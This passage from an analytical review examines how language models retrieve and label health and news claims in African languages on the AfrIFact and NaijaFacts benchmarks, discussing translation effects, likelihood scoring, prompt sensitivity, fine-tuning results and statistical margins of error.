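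BM25 also did well in a separate test of Amharic passage retrieval, which often used headlines as queries (Alemneh, Mekonnen and de Rijke, 2026, *The Multilingual Curse at the Retrieval Layer*). It scored 0.66, beating four of five multilingual embedding models. The best multilingual model scored 0.70, while a model trained only on Amharic scored 0.84 with about a fifth as many parameters. However, *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) found that BM25 retrieved almost nothing for most pairs of different languages, and that translating every document into English helped only when the query was also in English.

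Model size made little difference to sentence search. The largest Qwen3 model beat the smallest by about 0.03 on health and 0.02 on culture and news. AfriE5 beat both on the averages across African languages, but it improved on its base model by only 0.02 on health and 0.01 on culture and news.

### Did translation widen the health gap?

The health gap is just as large for BM25, which only matches words, as it is for embedding models. BM25 scores 0.78 in English and 0.38 on average in the African languages. Some of the cause must therefore lie in the texts or in how BM25 splits them into words, rather than in embedding models being better at English.

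Translation may have removed wording that the claims and documents shared. Annotators wrote the English health claims from the English documents, so they could reuse the documents' words. In the African languages, both the claims and the documents are translations. If an English claim and its evidence both contain "mild symptoms", a translator might use one phrase in the document and another in the claim. Both translations could be correct, but BM25 would have fewer shared words to match.

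In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) studied a task much like claim labelling, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found that translating the two sentences separately left them with fewer words in common, which affected the accuracy of models that relied on the overlap.

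AfrIFact's scores give some support to this explanation. In Shona, BM25 scored 0.80 on culture-and-news claims, which annotators wrote in Shona, and 0.43 on translated health claims. Shona grammar is the same in both, so it can't explain the difference by itself. BM25 also did clearly better on claims written in the original language than on translated ones in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba.

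Wolof and isiZulu don't fit as well. BM25 scored 0.45 on both parts in Wolof, and in isiZulu it scored slightly lower on culture and news than on health, although translators produced the health texts in those languages too. The two parts also differ in subject, document length and who wrote the claims. Mistakes in matching the English evidence to the translated sentences could also lower the health scores, although language coordinators checked the matches. Translation doesn't always prevent good retrieval, since AfriE5 scored 77.7 on Belebele's translated passages.

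Lost wording is only a possible explanation for the reported gap. Researchers could easily test it by counting how many words each claim shares with its evidence in each language. They could also translate the English claims into another language and back, which would change their wording but should keep their meaning. If the English score then fell sharply, much of the gap would come from how AfrIFact was built rather than from difficulty in searching African languages.

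### When the evidence is incomplete or altered

A search that misses relevant sentences leaves the fact-checking model with incomplete evidence, and a search of the open web can also return false evidence. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested both problems in English, German, Greek and Romanian, with 190 claims per language. None is an African language, and all have far more digital text than Wolof or Twi.

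Shah started with articles by professional fact-checkers and used a language model to remove sentences that revealed the verdict. A program then damaged the articles in one of four ways: deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, changing details in those similar sentences, or replacing sentences with unrelated ones. Each method affected either 40% or 70% of the sentences it targeted.

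With undamaged evidence, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 80% in English, 71% in German, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. Translating the claims into English raised the Greek score to 64% and the Romanian score to 51%. Changing details in the evidence did the most harm, reducing the English score to 22% at the lower level of damage and 17% at the higher level. Deleting the most relevant sentences at the lower level, which is closest to a failed search, reduced the English score to 56%.

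Shah counts only "refuted" as a correct answer, so these percentages seem to show how often a model answered "refuted", whether or not that was right. In German, Llama's 71% corresponds to 134 of the 190 claims, but only 109 are labelled refuted. Deleting the decisive sentence from the evidence makes "not enough evidence" a sensible answer, and changing the evidence to agree with the claim would make "supported" the correct label under AfrIFact's rules. Part of the fall in Llama's English score may therefore have occurred because Llama used the evidence it received.

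Shah also concludes that losses grow as languages have fewer resources, but Llama's results under the most damaging condition don't support this. Its English score fell by 63 points, while its Romanian score started at 18% and couldn't have fallen that far. The claims also differ between languages, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from language alone. A similar test on AfrIFact's health claims would avoid that problem, because researchers could delete the same evidence sentence in all eleven languages and check whether the model changed its answer to NEI.

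## How accurately do language models label the claims?

AfrIFact's labelling test gives every model the right document instead of making it search for one, so the scores measure how well a model compares a claim with a text. Azime and colleagues tested each step separately and left complete systems to later work.

### The four settings

Every prompt contains a claim and the whole document. In half of the tests, Azime and colleagues also included the evidence span that annotators had marked. They call the other half "without evidence", but "document only" is a clearer name because those prompts still include the document.

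They ran both versions zero-shot (no solved examples in the prompt) and three-shot (one solved example for each of the three labels, drawn at random from the validation split).

Azime and colleagues wrote the instructions in English, even when the document and claim were in Hausa or Twi, and told the models to use only the supplied text. For the open models, which anyone can download, they averaged the zero-shot scores across three versions of the instructions. They used only one version for GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, to save money, but the GPT tests still cost about $400.

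### Average scores in the African languages

The table shows the percentage of claims that each model labelled correctly, averaged over the ten African languages. The first number in each cell is the zero-shot score and the second is the three-shot score.

| Model | Health, document only | Health, with span | Culture and news, document only | Culture and news, with span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.5 / 80.5 | 78.6 / 77.9 | 79.6 / 79.6 | 81.9 / 83.0 |
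| Gemma 3 27B | 60.7 / 56.4 | 58.2 / 59.3 | 59.0 / 57.4 | 67.4 / 68.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.1 / 58.8 | 57.9 / 64.2 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.8 / 46.1 | 49.4 / 52.1 | 42.2 / 48.0 | 52.3 / 56.9 |
| Command R | 34.1 / 50.2 | 39.3 / 46.5 | 36.3 / 49.2 | 37.5 / 47.2 |
| AfriqueQwen-14B | 33.4 / 68.5 | 33.7 / 77.3 | 35.7 / 60.4 | 35.0 / 71.2 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 33.2 / 45.2 | 34.0 / 43.6 | 35.1 / 49.0 | 37.1 / 45.7 |
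| Qwen 3 14B | 26.2 / 37.9 | 35.3 / 47.5 | 38.7 / 45.9 | 36.4 / 55.0 |

Given the document but no examples, GPT-5.2 labeled about four claims in five correctly. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, labeled about three in five correctly. Most of the smaller models scored close to a third, which is what a program would get by always giving the same answer.

Larger Gemma models score higher. On culture and news with the span, the zero-shot average rises from 35.4% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 48.8% for 4 billion, 52.3% for 12 billion and 67.4% for 27 billion. AfriqueQwen-14B gains even more from three solved examples than Gemma does from this increase in size.

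There seem to be no published AfrIFact scores for models newer than GPT-5.2, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Afolabi and colleagues tested both on NaijaFacts, but that is a closed-book test, so its results can't replace AfrIFact scores.

### The same health claims in eleven languages

Because the health claims are parallel, scores are directly comparable across languages. These are the document-only results for GPT-5.2 and Gemma with no examples, and for AfriqueQwen-14B with three.

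| Language | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | AfriqueQwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| Amharic | 87.0 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Shona | 85.1 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Swahili | 84.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| Igbo | 83.7 | 63.7 | 71.3 |
| Hausa | 83.0 | 67.8 | 72.5 |
| Oromo | 82.5 | 59.7 | 72.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.1 | 45.2 | 70.9 |
| isiZulu | 80.7 | 64.9 | 71.9 |
| Twi | 79.2 | 44.2 | 54.6 |
| Wolof | 77.4 | 44.6 | 49.4 |

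GPT-5.2 got 616 of the 698 test claims right in English and 540 in Wolof. Its average score across the African languages is about 6 points below its English score, while Gemma's is about 19 points below. The two models are therefore much closer in English than in the African languages, so a developer who compared them only in English would underestimate the difference for a Yoruba or Twi speaker.

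Some of each gap may come from the translations, since a clumsy Wolof sentence is harder to judge than its clear English original. But translation quality can't explain why Gemma's gap is much larger, because both models received the same translations.

AfriqueQwen-14B's scores show that training on a language can make a model more accurate in it. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the model, described in *AfriqueLLM*, by training Alibaba's Qwen 3 further on 20 African languages, plus code, mathematics and translated text. Eight of AfrIFact's ten African languages are among the 20, and the model scored between 70.9% and 75.6% in each of them. In the other two, Twi and Wolof, it scored 54.6% and 49.4%. It did about as well in Oromo as in Hausa, even though Oromo had only 93 million tokens of raw text, which Yu and colleagues repeated several times during training.

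Twi and Wolof are also GPT-5.2's two weakest languages, although its scores in them are much closer to its scores in the other languages. Of the ten languages, these two have the least text in MADLAD, so many models were probably trained on little of either.

### Why so many scores are near 33%

The detailed results suggest that the models gave the same answer to almost every claim, although Azime and colleagues describe these scores as near-random.

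In the culture-and-news part, the share of "not enough information" (NEI) claims varies by language, and the zero-shot scores vary with it. The table compares that share with two models' scores when they had the evidence span. The health claims can't show this relationship clearly, because each label applies to about a third of them.

| Language | Share of claims labelled NEI | Tiny Aya Global | AfriqueQwen-14B |
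|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof | 38.3 | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| Shona | 38.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Amharic | 33.8 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Oromo | 33.3 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| Twi | 32.3 | 30.6 | 30.6 |

The two models come from different developers but have identical scores in all five languages. These scores differ slightly from the NEI share, as would be expected if the test split has a slightly different mix of labels from the full dataset. The scores also barely changed between the three versions of the instructions, whereas random guessing would have moved them by a point or two each time.

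A model can score 33% by guessing at random, which shows no sign that it understands the claims, or by always answering NEI, in which case it may understand them but fail to express this in the required form. AfriqueQwen-14B scored 33.7% on health claims when given the span and no examples, but 77.3% with three examples, so the first score clearly didn't measure how well it could read.

A few scores are well below the one-third expected from guessing. Qwen 3 14B averaged 26.2% on health claims from the document alone, and 22.8% in isiZulu. Random guessing on 698 claims with balanced labels would rarely score below 30%, so the model's answers must have depended on the claims in a way that made them wrong more often than guesses would be.

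### Likelihood scores and written answers

Part of the explanation may be how Azime and colleagues obtained the answers. They read GPT-5.2's label from the text it generated. For the open models, they mostly used a program that added each of the three labels in turn to the end of the prompt and calculated the probability the model assigned to it. The most probable label counted as the model's answer.

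A language model works with tokens, so the program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of a label's tokens:

log P(label | prompt) = Σ log P(token *j* | prompt, earlier tokens of the label)

This method gives the same result every time, and no program has to find the answer inside a longer reply. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) gives these reasons for using it in *CompMath-MCQ*, a mathematics benchmark. A program searching for the word SUPPORTS could mark a generated answer such as "The claim seems to be supported" as wrong.

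But an answer's likelihood can also depend on factors unrelated to the claim. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, point out that the raw score can favour short answers, because each extra token lowers it. One common correction divides the score by the number of characters in the answer. Another subtracts the answer's score without the question.

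AfrIFact's labels differ a lot in length. SUPPORTS has 8 characters, REFUTES has 7 and NOT_ENOUGH_INFORMATION has 22. Suppose a model gives them probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%. The raw scores are the natural logarithms of these, and SUPPORTS wins. Dividing by length reverses the result:

| Label | Probability | Log-probability | Divided by characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.100 |
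| REFUTES | 0.40 | −0.92 | −0.131 |
| NOT_ENOUGH_INFORMATION | 0.15 | −1.90 | −0.086 |

The highest score is the one closest to zero, so the correction selects the least probable label. If the published scores included this correction, it could explain much of the preference for NEI. Azime and colleagues mention no correction and write that they took the label with the highest log-likelihood. If they made no correction, length should count only slightly against NEI, because the instructions spell out the whole label and, once a model has read "NOT", the rest is almost certain. The preference would then have to come from the wording of the prompt or the models themselves. Researchers could find out by publishing how often each model chose each label.

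The two methods also give models different chances to work out an answer. Likelihood scoring takes the label immediately after "Answer:", while a model that generates text may be able to reason first, and one of the three prompts asks for a justification. GPT-5.2's lead over Gemma could therefore be partly due to the scoring method. To separate the effects of the scoring and the models, researchers would have to let Gemma generate its answers or score another strong model by likelihood.

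### How much the wording of the prompt matters

The three versions of the instructions are much the same. One begins by defining the labels, another describes the model as a professional fact-checker, and the third adds that the document may be in any language or variety. The first defines "Support" to mean that the claim is accurate, which confuses whether the claim is true with whether the document supports it.

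The choice of prompt had a large effect on Gemma 3 27B's scores on health claims. When the model labelled Hausa health claims from the document alone, its scores for the three prompts averaged 67.8% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, which for three values means the best and worst were at least 20 points apart. Across the ten African languages, the standard deviation averaged about 9 points on health claims but less than 2 on culture and news.

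GPT-5.2's published scores may benefit from the choice of prompt. Azime and colleagues write that they used "only the best prompt" for GPT-5.2, without explaining how they chose it, while the open models' zero-shot scores are averages that include their worst prompt. Using Gemma's best prompt in each language would raise its health average by roughly 5 to 12 points. GPT-5.2 would still lead by at least 9 points, so the choice of prompt accounts for only part of the gap.

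Qian and colleagues found that testing with several prompts was more informative than testing with one. They tracked models during training in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish, so the finding may not carry over exactly to finished models in Hausa.

### What three solved examples change

The largest improvement in AfrIFact's results is AfriqueQwen-14B's rise from 33.7% to 77.3% when the prompt includes three completed examples. The model is a pretrained checkpoint, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so it may not respond to a long list of instructions and a claim with a verdict. The examples give it a pattern to continue, in which a verdict follows each claim.

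Yu and colleagues expected this. In their own tests, they gave AfriqueQwen-14B and its sister models five solved examples on every task except mathematics, where they gave eight. Qian and colleagues also found five examples more informative than none for models at this stage. The zero-shot score is therefore a poor measure of AfriqueQwen-14B, and the "43%" improvement that Azime and colleagues highlight mostly reflects how poorly the zero-shot test suited the model.

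Solved examples don't help every pretrained model much. AfriqueGemma-12B, which Yu and colleagues made from Gemma 3 with a similar mix of training data, improved only from 36.5% to 37.9% on health claims with the span. They report that their Qwen-based models kept more of their ability in English and other widely used languages, and did well on long texts. Handling long texts might matter here because a three-shot prompt contains four documents.

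The examples made little difference for models that could already do the task. Compared with providing the document alone, adding examples lowered GPT-5.2's score by 2 points on health and didn't change it on culture and news. Command R, a model from Cohere, gained 29 points on the English health claims but only 16 on average in the African languages. The examples seem to have helped it do the task without making up for its weaker ability in those languages.

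With three examples and the span, AfriqueQwen-14B did better than GPT-5.2 on health claims in English and in seven of the eight African languages it was trained on. In Oromo, it scored 86.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 78.7%, but in Amharic, the exception, it scored 71.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 78.9%. GPT-5.2 did better without the span than with it. With each model in its better setting, AfriqueQwen-14B averaged 82.4% over the eight languages and GPT-5.2 averaged 83.6%. A health organisation working in Hausa or Shona could therefore get similar accuracy from a model it can run on its own machines, at least when someone has already found the right document and marked the right sentences.

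Azime and colleagues do not report how the score varies with the choice of examples. A different set of three might have changed the score noticeably, particularly for a model that depends on the examples this much.

### Why fine-tuning did worse than three examples

Azime and colleagues also trained AfriqueQwen-14B on AfrIFact's small training split. They used each claim twice, once with the evidence span and once without, and went through the data three times.

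The table shows average results across the African languages for the model before fine-tuning and after each of several fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's parameters, about 14 billion. LoRA leaves them fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. QLoRA does the same but saves memory by storing the fixed parameters less precisely, using 8 or 4 bits for each.

| AfriqueQwen-14B | Health, document only | Health, with span | Culture and news, document only | Culture and news, with span |
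|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no examples | 33.4 | 33.7 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 33.3 | 33.3 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 36.3 | 45.3 | 36.0 | 38.7 |
| LoRA | 46.0 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 43.5 |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 47.2 | 60.0 | 49.2 | 49.7 |
| Untrained, three examples | 68.5 | 77.3 | 60.4 | 71.2 |

The best fine-tuned version reached 60.0% on health with the span, 26 points above the same model without fine-tuning or examples. This gain and the gain from few-shot prompting are both measured from the same 33.7%, although the paper's summary describes fine-tuning as a further improvement after few-shot prompting, and Mbaye and colleagues repeat that description. With the span, fine-tuning ended 17 points below three-shot prompting on health and more than 21 points below it on culture and news. Azime and colleagues report no results for a fine-tuned model that was also given solved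 examples, so it isn't known whether the two gains would add up.

The fully fine-tuned model gave nearly every claim the same label. Azime and colleagues used similar settings for all the methods and did not search for better ones. The problem may have been the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), because a rate that suits LoRA is often too large when every parameter can change.

The other rows suggest that the training was also unstable. Storing parameters less precisely shouldn't make a model more accurate, yet 8-bit QLoRA beat ordinary LoRA in all four columns, while 4-bit QLoRA did much worse. Each method was run only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The results show only that this attempt at fine-tuning did worse than prompting.

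Fine-tuning changed how AfriqueQwen-14B used the evidence span. Without fine-tuning or examples, the span made no difference to the model's health score. After fine-tuning with 8-bit QLoRA, the span raised its score by almost 13 points on health, but by only half a point on culture and news.

### Why marking the evidence lowered GPT-5.2's health score

Pointing out the sentences that settle a claim lowered GPT-5.2's average score on health claims in African languages from 82.5% to 78.6%, even though it should make the claims easier to label. The score fell in all eleven languages, with drops ranging from 2.3 points in Swahili to 6.0 in Amharic.

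Azime and colleagues looked at the errors and found that the span made models more cautious. On health claims, models wrongly answered SUPPORTS less often but chose NEI (not enough information) more often. For GPT-5.2, the increase in NEI answers must have outweighed any benefit from fewer wrong SUPPORTS answers.

The instructions may have encouraged this. When the prompt includes a span, it tells the model to judge the claim by that evidence only, even though the prompt also contains the whole document. For example, the claim might be that the town council rebuilt 40 stalls at Kofa Market in 2020, and an annotator might have marked only the sentence "The town council rebuilt them the following year with metal roofs". A model that followed the instructions would have to answer NEI, because that sentence doesn't say what "them" refers to or which year it was. The recorded label would still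 be SUPPORTS, so the model's answer would be marked wrong.

The project copied the English spans to the other ten languages, so incomplete spans would also explain why the score fell in every language. Researchers could test this by checking the spans for claims that GPT-5.2 labeled correctly without the span but incorrectly with it.

The effect differs for other models and subjects. Gemma 3 12B gained almost 10 points on health with the span. GPT-5.2 gained an average of 2 points on culture and news, but its score rose from 69.2% to 82.0% in isiZulu and fell from 91.5% to 78.0% in Twi. Gemma 3 27B's health score fell from 71.7% to 40.2% in Amharic but rose in Shona. Badly matched Amharic sentences could explain the drop, but AfriqueQwen-14B, with three examples, lost less than 3 points on the same material.

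Azime and colleagues suggest that the span's small average effect means models often rely on information from their training. These results alone don't show this, because the document-only prompt contains the same sentences, unmarked.

If "not enough information" (NEI) claims have a blank instead of an evidence span, one solved example could also teach a model to answer NEI for any claim with a blank. AfriqueQwen-14B's three-shot score on the English culture-and-news claims rose from 86.9% to 99.9% when it had the span. That is about one error in 650 claims, even though two annotators would disagree on whether NEI applied for roughly 13% of the English claims. These claims may also be easy, since GPT-5.2 scored 97.5% on them from the document alone. Separate scores for each label would show how much of AfriqueQwen-14B's gain came from NEI claims.

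### How precise the scores are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate how much a score depends on which claims happen to be in the test set. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent claims right, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a model with 80% accuracy on the 650 culture-and-news test claims in one language, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 650), or about 1.6 points. The interval is therefore about 3 points either way, from 77% to 83%.

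The uncertainty is greater for a difference between two scores, because both could be off. GPT-5.2 scored 10.9 points lower on health claims in Wolof than in English. The margin of error is about 3.9 points if the two scores are treated as independent, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between English and Amharic is only 1.3 points, with a margin of about 3.5, so the results don't show that GPT-5.2 is any worse at labeling these claims in Amharic.

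The health claims are the same in every language, so researchers could narrow these margins by comparing the answers claim by claim. A claim that is hard in both languages lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. Miller recommends this paired method whenever two sets of answers cover the same questions. It requires each model's individual answers, not just the published percentages.

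The formula also assumes that the claims are independent, but AfrIFact's are not fully independent. Annotators wrote about nine claims for each health document, and a model that misreads a document may get several of them wrong. Miller measured this effect on two English reading tests and found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence on a test with about 16 questions per passage, and 10% larger on a test with about three. AfrIFact's health claims fall between the two, so the real margin for a single language could be 5 or 6 points instead of 3.

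AfrIFact's health average is based on translations of the same 698 claims in ten languages, so its 6,980 answers are not independent, and averaging them reduces the margin of error less than it otherwise would. Treating these answers as independent gives GPT-5.2's average of 82.5% a margin of about 0.9 points. If a model always got a claim right in all ten languages or wrong in all ten, the margin would be about 2.8 points, the same as for one language. The true margin is probably somewhere in between, before allowing for claims that share a document. A lead of 1 or 2 points on the health average is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

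## Do the scores measure reading, language or knowledge?

AfrIFact's labelling scores mainly measure how well a model reads, because every prompt includes the document. A model could in principle label every claim about cholera correctly without ever having encountered the word.

A model can also reach the right label without reading the document. WHO pages contain a lot of widely known information, such as how cholera spreads, and a model that learned it in training can label claims from memory. The instruction to use only the supplied text discourages this but can't prevent it. A high score therefore doesn't show how much the model relied on the document.

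### What marked evidence can reveal

Marking the evidence span had only a small effect, which Azime and colleagues took as a sign that models rely on internal knowledge. But the prompt includes the sentences needed to judge the claim whether or not they are marked.

Marking the right sentence in the document could leave a model's answers unchanged for very different reasons. The model might rely only on the document, not on what it learned in training, and find the sentence by itself. It might also ignore the document and answer from memory, or answer NEI to every claim.

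Giving models text that contradicts known facts would show whether they answer from the text or from memory. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) gave 14 open models false statements about famous people and asked questions that the statements answered. When told that George Washington lives in India and asked where he lives, Llama-3-70B replied that the statement was wrong and that he had lived in the United States. The reply was factually correct but failed the task, which was to answer from the supplied text. The models made more of these errors in English, French, Swahili and Turkish, which were also languages in which they recalled facts relatively well.

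AfrIFact's documents probably agree most of the time with what models have learned, so recall would usually help. If it helps more in English than in Wolof, part of the score gap between those languages comes from recall rather than reading.

The error analysis by Azime and colleagues may show models answering from memory. On culture-and-news claims, marking the evidence reduced the number of NEI claims that models labelled SUPPORTS. Some of those claims may be true even though the document doesn't settle them, and a model that recognised one might choose SUPPORTS. But the models may instead have chosen SUPPORTS because the claim and the document were about the same subject. Researchers could check which NEI claims are true. If the wrong SUPPORTS answers were mostly on true claims, memory would be the more likely cause.

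### How NaijaFacts separates language from knowledge

NaijaFacts uses closed-book questions, so a model has to recall the answer. It can fail because it handles the language of the question less well (a language effect) or because it doesn't hold the fact in any language (a knowledge effect). To separate the two effects, Afolabi and colleagues asked for the same fact in five languages and asked the same question about three countries.

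Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, and then translated them into English. Most ask for a number from a census or health survey, such as the average number of children per woman. The Nigerian answers come from official publications. An AI research tool looked up the equivalent official figures for the United Kingdom and the United States, and the question writers checked them.

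This gives 1,500 questions per model. Each model was prompted to give only the answer. Claude Opus 5 then compared each answer with the official one and accepted small differences in rounding, such as 89% for 88.9%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight models.

| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
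| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yoruba | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

In English, models scored about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the UK and the US. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered scores by 9 points on Nigeria, 22 on the UK and 24 on the US. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge effect outweighs the language effect, since the 30-point gap is more than three times the 9-point drop on Nigeria.

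The country matters more than the language, but that threefold ratio depends on where the comparison starts. The 30-point loss starts from an accuracy of about 50%, while the 9-point loss starts from 20%, where accuracy has much less room to fall. If both comparisons start from English questions about the UK and the US, switching the country to Nigeria lowers accuracy by 30 points and switching the language to Yoruba lowers it by 23.

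Proportions show this more clearly. Asking in Yoruba removes 44% of the correct answers about Nigeria, 44% of those about the UK and 47% of those about the US. Asking about Nigeria instead of the other two countries removes between 57% and 61% in every language. The two losses therefore seem to multiply. Models keep about 40% of their accuracy when the country changes and about 54% when the language changes to Yoruba, which predicts

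49.7% × 0.40 × 0.54 ≈ 11%

for Yoruba questions about Nigeria. The measured figure is 11.2%. Language does as much damage to Nigerian facts as to British ones, in proportion to what the models know.

The country comparison doesn't measure only knowledge either, because the answer to the same question can be easier to guess for one country than for another. The British and American sets include figures on water and sanitation, many of which are probably close to 100%, so a model could guess them without having learned them. The Nigerian figures are probably harder to guess.

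Afolabi and colleagues also argue that a country's prominence online can't explain the Nigerian deficit, because models did equally well on the US and the UK even though the US has a much larger presence. This comparison is weak evidence about a country with far less coverage, because the US and the UK both receive so much that more may make no difference.

### Strong and weak models fail differently

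The averages combine models with very different problems. These are their scores on the Nigerian questions, as percentages.

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen3 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
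| N-ATLaS | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

With 100 questions, a score of 28% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so GPT-5.6's 31% in Igbo doesn't show that the model does better in Igbo than in English. Mistral Large 3's fall from 17% to 2% is much harder to attribute to chance.

The models differ more on the British and American questions. In English, the three strongest scored between 66% and 79%. When the questions were in Nigerian languages, the average scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 changed by between −6 and +3 points, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost 28 to 32 points, about two thirds of their accuracy. For GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, missing Nigerian statistics are therefore a much bigger problem than Nigerian languages, but Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 have both problems.

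N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1 are 8-billion-parameter models that their developers adapted to Nigerian or other African languages. Neither beat the three strongest models in any language. Adapting a model to a language evidently doesn't teach it a country's statistics, though the small size of these two models may account for much of the difference.

Afolabi and colleagues found no sign that models favour their developers' own country. The three American models scored 1 point higher, 8 points lower and 7 points higher on the US than on the UK.

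### Does answering in English rule out a language problem?

A model might know a Nigerian fact but be unable to express it in Yoruba. To test this, Afolabi and colleagues kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 points for Pidgin and 1.9 for Yoruba, and fell by 0.9 for Hausa and 0.2 for Igbo. They conclude that difficulty expressing answers is not the main cause of errors, and that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact asked in Yoruba does not know the fact.

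The results support the conclusion about expression. It was also never likely to be the main difficulty, because most of the answers are numbers.

The conclusion about knowledge doesn't follow. To answer a Yoruba question, a model has to understand it, retrieve the fact and write the answer, and this test made only the writing easier. That raised accuracy on the Yoruba questions from 11.2% to about 13%, compared with 20.1% on the same questions in English. The remaining gap of about 7 points must come mainly from understanding or retrieval.

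The paper includes an item on the age range of the women interviewed for a 2024 survey, which was 15 to 49. All eight models answered correctly in English, but only four did in Yoruba. Seven answered correctly in Pidgin, six in Hausa and five in Igbo.

Across the whole Nigerian set, the eight models gave 161 correct answers in English and 90 in Yoruba. So in at least 71 cases, or 44% of the correct English answers, a model answered the English question correctly but failed on the Yoruba version.

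Aggarwal and colleagues give an example of a misreading that looks like missing knowledge. Llama-3-70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English. When asked in Hindi, it took the name for part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil. Having it answer the Hindi question in English would not have helped, because it had misread the question.

A better experiment would have the model translate each Yoruba question into English before answering, and have Yoruba speakers check the translations. A wrong translation would suggest that the model had misread the question. If the translation was right but the answer was wrong, researchers could check whether the model had answered the original English question correctly. If it had, the model has the fact but failed to retrieve it when asked in Yoruba. If it failed in English too, it probably lacks the fact, although one short answer can't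 prove that.

### One survey and one judge

Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from the report of the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. The Nigerian score therefore largely tests whether a model has learned that report's tables. The American answers are less concentrated, with 26 from a single report.

Afolabi and colleagues argue that recency doesn't explain why the facts are difficult, since models did no better on the 2006 census (9.2%) than on the 2024 survey (8.6%). But only three questions concern the 2006 census, and the 9.2% is 11 correct answers out of 120, which is too few to show whether recency matters.

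Models correctly answered 59.8% of 11 questions about the statistical system across the five languages, such as what the initials of the National Population Commission stand for. Their accuracy on the other 89 questions was only about 10%, and the 11 questions accounted for about 43% of all the correct answers about Nigeria.

The judge, Claude Opus 5, was also one of the eight models. It compared answers with fixed official ones, which leaves less room for favouritism than rating an essay. It also scored GPT-5.6 higher than itself in the Nigerian languages, with averages of 27% and 24%. But no person or second model checked its verdicts.

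Using a model to judge answers in Yoruba and Igbo adds another risk. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) note in *M-Prometheus* that most judge models have been optimised only for English. A judge's own knowledge can also override the answer key. When Aggarwal and colleagues tried Llama-3-70B as a judge, it rejected the answer that Catherine the Great lived in India, although this matched both the supplied text and the answer key. A NaijaFacts judge could make a similar mistake if it had learned a figure for Nigeria that differed from the one in the answer key. Speakers of each language could estimate the judge's error rate by marking a random sample of answers themselves.

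### What models know about 54 countries

To see whether Nigeria was unusual, Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 between 118 and 125 questions in English about each of Africa's 54 countries. A program took the statistical answers directly from World Bank and Demographic and Health Surveys databases.

| Subject | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
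| Statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |

The overall score was 40.1%, but this mostly reflects the decision to make four fifths of the questions statistical. Scores by country ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%.

Claude Opus 5 would appear to know Africa well on a benchmark that covered only capitals, leaders and landmarks, but poorly on one that covered only fertility and mortality. Its high culture score is based on about 13 questions per country on prominent subjects, so it is little evidence that the model knows about local customs or home remedies.

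Models also do poorly on local numbers outside Africa. Afolabi and colleagues cite LocalBench, a test about American counties, in which accuracy was 56.8% on narrative questions and under 15.5% on numerical ones. They suggest that models learn mostly from prose, while official statistics are in tables in PDF reports. This could explain why numbers are hard, but not by itself why Nigerian numbers are harder than British ones, since Britain publishes tables too. Perhaps journalists and websites repeat the British figures in prose more often.

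If this explanation is right, giving models the tables when they answer should help more than training them on more text. Nobody has tried this with NaijaFacts. A model given the tables would still have to find the right row and read it correctly, so it would need the skills that AfrIFact tests.

### Why a test of culture pointed to language

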